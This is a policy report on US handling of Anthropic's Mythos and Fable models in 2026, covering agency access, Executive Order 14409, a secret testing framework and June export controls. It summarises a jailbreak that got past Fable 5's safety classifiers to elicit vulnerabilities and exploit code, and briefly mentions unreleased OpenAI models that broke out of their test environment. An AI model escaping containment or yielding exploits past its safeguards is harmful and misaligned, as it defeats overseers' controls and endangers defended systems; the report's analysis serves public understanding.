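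The White House considered options ranging from better access for agencies to a safety review before release. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) noted that many of the ideas had already appeared in President Biden's Order 14110. David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI, seemed to favour a staggered release for models like Mythos. Hassett compared the possible reviews to the approval of new medicines, and other officials had to retract the comparison. By mid-May, disagreements had stalled the planned executive action, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), and one industry source thought the administration might wait for the outcome of the president's trip to Beijing. The president did not sign Order 14409 until June.

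### Who had the model

Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) showed on 21 April how uneven access was. The table combines that report with later ones.

| Body | Reported access to Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| NSA | Using the model by 21 April |
| Testing centre (Commerce Department) | Testing the model by 21 April |
| Treasury | Still negotiating on 21 April |
| CISA | No access on 21 April; full access around 10 June |
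| Pentagon, for its general work | Using older Claude models in late April, without the latest updates |
| Technology chiefs at several agencies | Still without White House guidance on 10 June |

The legal dispute does not explain which agencies got access first. The NSA was among the first federal users, even though it is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a risk. The Department of Homeland Security was free to deal with the company, but its agency CISA waited about nine weeks after the announcement for access.

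CISA had also lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting up to $707 million and as many as 766 more jobs. A source told Axios that President Trump associated the agency with its former director Chris Krebs, who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). In April CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". But nobody has shown that the cuts caused the delay, and by late May the agency was planning to hire again.

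In June, senior technology officials at several agencies were still complaining that they had no direction on how to get the model or use it on their networks, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Washington Technology, 2026). *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Washington Technology, 2026), published a day after that article, described a proposal for CISA to coordinate scans of federal networks. CISA received full access at about that time. On 17 June, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the access had come about a week earlier and that the agency still had no clear guidance from the White House.

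By early July, CISA was using the model to search the government's code repositories for flaws that foreign spies or criminals could use, three people told Reuters (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). Glasswing's partners were least likely to fix this kind of software, because outside companies do not maintain it.

### The test on classified systems

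The intelligence agencies had meanwhile tested the model on some of the government's most sensitive networks. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "This tool broke into almost all of our classified systems," and added that it had taken hours, not weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

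An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more cautious version twelve days later. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run the test together through Project Glasswing. The official said that the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

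Both accounts describe a test that produced serious results within hours. They differ on whether the model broke into the systems and how many systems had problems. Warner was repeating what a general had said and may have shortened a more technical explanation. The official spoke anonymously and may have wanted to calm people. Mythos's record on Firefox makes successful exploitation plausible but does not confirm Warner's version.

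Even if the model did break in, the conditions of the test matter. Constantin (2026) stressed in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that defenders ran this exercise on their own networks, and nobody has claimed that an outsider got in. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so a real attacker would first have to reach them. Neither account specifies whether the testers gave the model source code or a starting point inside the network, either of which would make its task much easier.

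The test exposed weaknesses in the agencies' secret systems, but it was also good for readiness because the agencies found them before any known attack with a similar tool. They could do this because they had the model. Civilian agencies without it could not run the same check.

### Did the lack of a policy harm readiness?

The Institute for Progress's claim that the government was "largely unprepared" for Mythos despite more than a year of warnings seems too broad. Anthropic told officials about the model in advance, the testing centre examined it, and the Treasury warned the banks immediately. The government did much worse at deciding who should have access to the model and telling agencies how to use it.

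The evidence for delay, uneven access and missing guidance is fairly strong. OMB's denial is on the record, and two news organisations saw Barbaccia's email. The evidence of CISA's wait comes from unnamed sources, but several reports from April to July are consistent with each other, and neither CISA nor Anthropic denied the first when Axios asked.

Any claim that the delay made people less safe is an inference. Proving it would require evidence that CISA found a serious flaw in the summer that it could have found and fixed in the spring, and that an attacker had a real chance to use it in between. CISA has not published what it found, and no public report connects a breach to the delay.

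The harm may have been limited. Agencies run Windows, Linux and the main web browsers, so they benefited from the partners' repairs without having the model. They could also have searched their own code with GPT-5.5 or other tools. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives later wrote to the administration that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and weaponising exploits. They wrote to oppose the June restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, so they had a reason to play down the danger, but Epoch AI's results on finding flaws partly support them.

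Some of the delay may also have been prudent. A tool that can write exploits is dangerous in a badly protected account, and agencies vary in how well they protect theirs, so Barbaccia's wish for safeguards was sensible. But nine weeks is a long time for a cyber defence agency to wait, especially one that Anthropic had briefed before the release.

The feud with Anthropic explains much of what happened. Without it, OMB would have had no directive to reverse, and technology chiefs would not have needed to ask whether they could legally use the company's products. The feud may also have weakened federal testing. Ball wrote that the White House dismissed the testing centre's newly hired director because he came from Anthropic. Agencies would probably have had the model sooner if a company on good terms with the administration had built it.

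But the feud cannot explain why the NSA had the model and CISA did not, or why the White House had no set process for answering Anthropic's request to add 70 organisations. Any developer that restricted a model's release would have run into the same problems, because nobody had decided in advance which agencies should get such a model first or who could approve wider access.

A standing evaluation mandate would have fixed only part of this. The testing centre already had Mythos through voluntary cooperation, so a legal power to test it would have added little in April. That power would matter more if a company in a similar dispute refused to cooperate. To get the model to CISA faster, Congress or the president would have had to decide separately which defenders receive a dangerous model, how soon, and under what safeguards.

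## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished testing framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order, which takes up three pages of the Federal Register, specified who would judge whether a model is dangerous and how the government could examine it early. It also set up a body to pass reports of software flaws to the people who fix them. Officials then wrote a seven-page framework to implement the order's main part, but the White House has refused to publish the framework.

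### From the May draft to the June order

The president began his term promising to free AI companies from government constraints. Fifteen months later, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. On 20 May Axios reported that the draft order had one part on cyber defence and another on "covered frontier models".

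President Trump called off the signing the next day. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) cites reports that he feared the order would hold American developers back in competing with China. The draft reportedly asked developers to share covered models with the government for up to 90 days. The version he signed twelve days later cut the period to 30.

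Developers had good reason to want the shorter period. They release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so a model held for 90 days might be out of date by the time customers got it. But the Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify some risks.

### Cyber defence and the clearinghouse

Section 2 of the order gives agencies a list of tasks, most due within 30 days. The Committee on National Security Systems and the Pentagon each had to "prioritize" the defence of their own networks. The Office of Management and Budget had to look for existing grant money that could pay for AI tools to detect flaws.

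CISA had a larger task. It had to issue binding directives for civilian agencies, expand the services that offer them AI-based defences, and help agencies, states and infrastructure operators obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The last of these duties is the order's most direct response to the problems of April, when CISA itself was among those without access to Mythos, which it waited nine weeks to get. But CISA can pass on only the access that developers agree to give.

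The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. When several organisations scan the same popular program with similar models, they find many of the same flaws, and the program's maintainers have to sort through the duplicates. The clearinghouse is meant to divide up the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which need fixing first, and help distribute the repairs.

The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a lawsuit over the order's secrecy, notes that the announcement named no participating company, terms of participation or legal authority.

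GOLD EAGLE also depends on a law that Congress has kept alive through short extensions. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then extended it twice, most recently to 30 September 2026. In August the Senate voted to extend it again, to 11 December. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) quotes a senior official who said at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Companies may well hesitate to join a programme whose legal protection could disappear within months.

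### How a model becomes "covered"

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes the designation after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and the Pentagon.

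The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to the model, and help the government choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The order does not define "trusted partner" and says only that early access should promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

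In the Federal Register text, the government's 30 days run before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many news reports instead describe them as a period before public release. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March, its partners might receive it on 31 March and the public in May or later, because the order sets no length for the partners' stage.

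The wait therefore affects defenders first, since a software company that needs the model to repair its own code may have to wait up to 30 days while officials examine the model. The wording also fits poorly with a developer that plans to release a model directly to the public, without a partner stage.

The benchmark measures only cyber skill, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. President Biden's Order 14110 had required companies to report tests for both dangers. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* pointed out that the new approach may replace the computing thresholds the government used to rely on. That would be an improvement, because a strong model can fall far below such a threshold, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. But a developer can calculate its own computing use, while it has to ask the government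 about a classified score.

The order does not mention the testing centre. It mentions the centre's parent, NIST, once, as a body the lead agencies consult while designing the benchmark and the framework. NIST is not among those the NSA director consults about a designation. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive their major new models before and after release, so the order gives no definite role to the federal staff with the most practice at testing such models.

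The order also gives no one power over a developer. It cites no statute on AI, and the few laws it cites either define the government's secret networks or criminalize fraud and computer intrusion. Section 3 ends with the clause that rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

That clause limits only what officials can read into section 3, while section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, which some critics regard as de facto licensing. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that hands over its model and later objects to how an agency used it would have to sue under another law.

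### The deadlines

Most of the section 2 tasks were due on 2 July, and the benchmark and framework on 1 August. The White House announced GOLD EAGLE twelve days after the deadline for forming it, but said it had already begun receiving reports of flaws, so the Treasury may have formed it on time.

The framework appears to have met its deadline. A White House official told Axios that it was complete by 1 August (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), and the government later listed a version dated 31 July. The official's statement did not cover the benchmark, and without it the NSA director has no agreed score for making a designation.

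The remaining tasks are harder to judge, partly because the order sets so few measurable requirements. An agency told to "prioritize" cyber defence can report at any time that it has done so.

### What the companies saw in August

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline. But on the morning of 4 August, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had yet to see the framework's details. Both accounts could be right if the companies had read a draft but not the final text.

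The White House presented the framework to industry staff later that day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies largely relied on memory afterwards, according to Axios.

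The White House has not published a list of participants. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but it is unclear whether anyone signed anything. Public knowledge of the contents comes mainly from unnamed sources who spoke to Axios and other outlets. The table compares their accounts with the order.

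| Matter | Executive Order 14409 | The framework, as sources described it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | Exempt, with a statement that nothing restricts them after release |
| Stage of development | Models "under development" | As close to public release as possible |
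| Reviewers | NSA director designates; "the Federal Government" gets access | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| Protection of the model | Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on access by employees |
| Incidents before release | Nothing | No process for public reporting |

The loose definition is surprising because a benchmark was meant to replace judgement with a score. According to one source, the government's message to developers about what counts as a frontier model amounts to "you know what I mean". A large company in regular contact with officials can probably work with that, but a smaller one can't easily tell whether it should submit a model.

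Because the framework exempts open models, it does not cover the Chinese systems that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those systems because it depends on cooperation (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). He is right about Chinese developers, but the exemption also covers American ones, who might well cooperate. Testing before release is arguably more useful for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot withdraw an open model after a bad result.

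Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang is a prominent advocate of open models, took part in the meetings. Huang had met the president and the commerce secretary the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but nobody has shown that this influenced the exemption. Some makers of open models would prefer to be included because they fear that customers will choose closed models that appear to have government approval. Officials told the industry on 4 August that they were considering an extension to open models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

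Asking for nearly finished models makes the test results more relevant, because the government tests something close to what the public will use. But it leaves the developer little time to fix problems, and the developer's own staff may already have used the model for months. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in July were unreleased, so a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent the escape. The reported limits on employees would restrict internal use only during the review.

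### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were taking part and under what legal authority, and it asked the same questions about GOLD EAGLE. The national cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the government to release the records by the end of the month, while Congress was debating the information-sharing law. By 15 September the government had sent 132 pages. The group shared them with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, who wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

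The two sides then told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents naming trusted partners, and anything identifying the legal authority for the two programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

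On 30 October the government refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), on a little-known news site, summarises the refusal letter and the accompanying index, which describes each record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the refusal was lawful.

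The index lists 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first was sent five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving partners before they had settled the rules for approval.

The government says it withheld those messages because the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. If most partners are existing customers of the big AI companies, choosing them this way favours large firms. A rural water utility that has never bought access to a frontier model is unlikely to be on such a list, even though protecting critical infrastructure is one of the order's stated reasons for early access.

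The government pointed to only one record on legal authority, a draft executive order dated 24 May, three days after the president called off the signing. The draft includes discussion between the national cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It reveals little about the legal reasoning, but a truly voluntary programme needs little authority. The question of authority becomes serious if a company that declines has reason to fear export controls or the loss of federal contracts.

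The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Either the agencies did not find any or the clearinghouse was running without written ones.

### The reasons for secrecy

In August the White House gave hardly any reason for not publishing the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

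In its October letter, the government gave several reasons for withholding the text, first that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it cited for this applies only to properly classified information, but classification is hard to reconcile with the official's remark and with companies having marked up a draft. Officials may have classified the text later, or classified only some passages. The government also cited the 2015 information-sharing law and exemptions for confidential business information, legal advice and presidential communications.

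Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the benchmark's questions leaked, developers could train models to score well or badly on them. A list of organisations holding an unreleased model would help anyone trying to steal it. Protect Democracy says it wants the participants' names but not the benchmark or the thresholds, and the government has the better case for keeping those names secret.

The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker. A developer can hardly follow a voluntary process without knowing how to submit a model, who will examine it and what happens to it afterwards. A hospital group that wants to become a trusted partner has the same problem. Protect Democracy adds that independent testers cannot tell whether the government checks for the behaviour that led to the July attack on Hugging Face, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner,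 2026) points out that it is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain's AISI, which tests many of the same models.

Critics of the secrecy disagree about other aspects of AI policy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the government regulates AI too heavily, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the testing in public. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

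### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September President Trump signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

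The president published this text the same day. It relies on private auditors, while the framework relies on federal reviewers. He called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Reports differ slightly on who leads it: *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its head alongside Clayton. According to Fortune, the Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators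 and AI companies.

The Force is only loosely connected to Order 14409. The order gives no task to the director of national intelligence or the Federal Trade Commission, and assigns designations to the NSA director and the clearinghouse to the Treasury. The two efforts share some people, since Bessent belongs to the Force and runs the department behind GOLD EAGLE, and the NSA is one of the intelligence agencies that Clayton coordinates. But if Clayton and the NSA director disagreed about a model, the order would give the decision to the NSA director, and Clayton would need the president's support to prevail. A company with an alarming test result that October could reasonably have called the NSA, the testing centre, the national cyber director, the Treasury or Clayton's office.

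## The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Order 14409, which includes a clause against mandatory licensing. His administration then twice limited who could use a new American AI model that month. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company shut both down for every customer. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the White House's request.

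### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. The company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would probably still get nothing dangerous.

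Before the launch, federal staff, Britain's AISI, several private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had also told the government several times when it planned to release Fable, and that officials did not object.

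Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that other companies' frontier models worried him too. Axios reported that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

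Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June conflict. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that a caller at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. David Sacks, who was still advising the White House on AI, wrote that the administration had asked chief executive Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Both sides agree that Anthropic argued the problem was minor and left the models up.

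Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off Americans as well.

### The evidence for the jailbreak

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", while Anthropic considered it routine defensive work.

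When Anthropic tested weaker models, its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions any defender would ask. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report.

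This is good evidence that the demonstration itself gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked if someone had kept trying, which is what a worried official would want to know. Anthropic said the technique worked only on the category of mostly harmless requests that Fable blocked as a precaution. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government.

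The government has not published any evidence of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's testing centre, S&P Global (2026) reported. His answer doesn't settle whether the centre had looked at the jailbreak before the letter went out, about a day after Jassy's call. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the government had relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert-led evaluation.

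The centre tested Fable's safeguards during the talks that followed. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both the original and improved safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that Commerce had found inadequate.

Officials had other worries about Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos. The company later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

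Semafor also reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that nobody has explained the basis for that suspicion, and that Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it. Given this history, Amazon's report probably explains the timing of the order better than the whole decision.

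An official gave Axios another reason on the day of the letter, saying that the models had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were "hardened", perhaps within a few weeks. The concern was plausible, since Senator Warner had described Mythos's results on classified networks the day before. But while Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, it could not meet this condition, which depended on repairs to the government's own networks.

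### How export law came to cover an AI model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Usually the department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a rule that applies to everyone. An is-informed letter is faster because it immediately binds a single company. The bureau had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler testified that is-informed letters do not need their approval and that this one had no interagency review.

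Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If an American chip company in Texas shows controlled designs to an engineer from India who works there on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to India, because she has acquired the technology and could take it home. The rule does not apply to citizens or permanent residents.

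Commerce did not publish the letter, so lawyers first had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested the power to block exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, which Commerce had used in its letters about chips. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, and it instead cited the 2018 act's provision on emerging technologies and a regulation on items that might end up with foreign military intelligence services. Gizmodo pointed out that the letter did not mention cybersecurity or a jailbreak.

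The military intelligence regulation is a poor match for what Commerce did. It concerns a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But the firm found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person.

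### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Fable users send text to a server and get text back, but they never receive the weights or the source code. This is the main legal objection to the order, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why chatting with a model probably does not count as an export. In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that briefly seeing an item, or having potential access to it, is not a release unless it reveals the underlying technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. Handing over object code is not treated as a release even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

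Three of the bureau's own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also support the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and the technology industry has long relied on them, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such use under export law. The vote suggests many legislators thought the bureau lacked the power to regulate it, although Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

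The government's best case starts with access to the model's weights. The deemed-export rule probably applies when an Anthropic engineer who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a permanent resident works directly with the weights, because that engineer has access to the technology itself. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that the model's answers may also count as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. If Fable writes part of such a tool for someone in another country, Anthropic has arguably exported it.

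Commerce could also argue that enough ordinary access to a model hands over the technology through distillation, in which a developer asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese companies of doing this. Commerce could defend the blanket ban as a precaution, since Anthropic could not tell its users apart and officials did not trust the filters to stop every dangerous answer.

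These arguments are strong when applied to foreign employees who handle the weights but weak when applied to ordinary customers. The argument about the models' answers would justify controlling exploit code, but Commerce restricted the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone develop. The argument about distillation is hard to reconcile with the treatment of object code. Rozenshtein, writing before the text was public, found the legal framework "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

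Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gives a court less reason to settle the question. The bureau could still send a similar letter to another company, whose lawyers would face the same uncertainty.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse. The first concession came on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

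An annex named the approved organisations. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 stayed restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That order makes sense if the government cared mainly about who had the model, because it could check a short list of American organisations but not Fable's users.

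Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned the next day. Many Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated their access with the government.

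The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic thus made Fable somewhat less useful to programmers to block something that, according to Anthropic's own tests, anyone could get from Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic also committed to giving the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, join the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. Neither side has published an agreement, and Anthropic described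 the commitments as partly a continuation of existing work, so it is hard to tell how much the government had demanded.

The company also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates jailbreaks by how much they let a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they take to use, and how easily other people could find them. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. If officials and the company had already agreed on such a scale by 12 June, they would at least have known which points they disagreed on.

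The law firm Spencer Fane titled its analysis of the outcome *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Commerce withdrew one letter but did not give up its claim that it could send another.

### What the shutdown cost defenders and foreign users

Security researchers objected that the order took a good tool away from the people who protect computer systems. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, so a model that refuses to look for flaws is of little use to them. "All AI models need to be able to help defenders in exactly this way," Moussouris told Axios. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, wanted the government to focus on making systems harder to attack. He had just used a less powerful Claude model to build working ransomware in a demonstration.

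Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* objected more broadly that the danger comes from the general rise in AI capabilities, not from any one model. Z.ai's release of the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Fable was offline, supports this view, because no American export order could restrict that model.

The restrictions did limited harm to defenders. The order named only the two new models, and Anthropic said access to all its others would continue. CISA was using Mythos Preview in mid-June, so the most important federal defenders still had a strong tool. They and the Glasswing partners lost the newest version for at least two weeks. Smaller companies that had never had access to Mythos lost Fable and had to return to models like Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Nobody has linked an attack to the loss of access.

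Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable when it became unavailable. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 French presidential election, warned that a country that depends on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight". The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

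Their complaint is fair by Washington's own standards. A week before the letter, President Trump signed the national security memorandum NSPM-11, which directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observed that the government then made Anthropic do this to allies. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, found it baffling that an administration willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China would cut off friendly governments.

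Competitors saw a selling point in the restrictions. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", Lawfare reported, and even the American defence contractor Palantir suggested that customers abroad consider open-weight models. Foreign hospitals and banks that switch will be less exposed to sudden orders from Washington, but they may end up with weaker safeguards and tools, and American officials will have less influence over what they use.

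### The request to OpenAI

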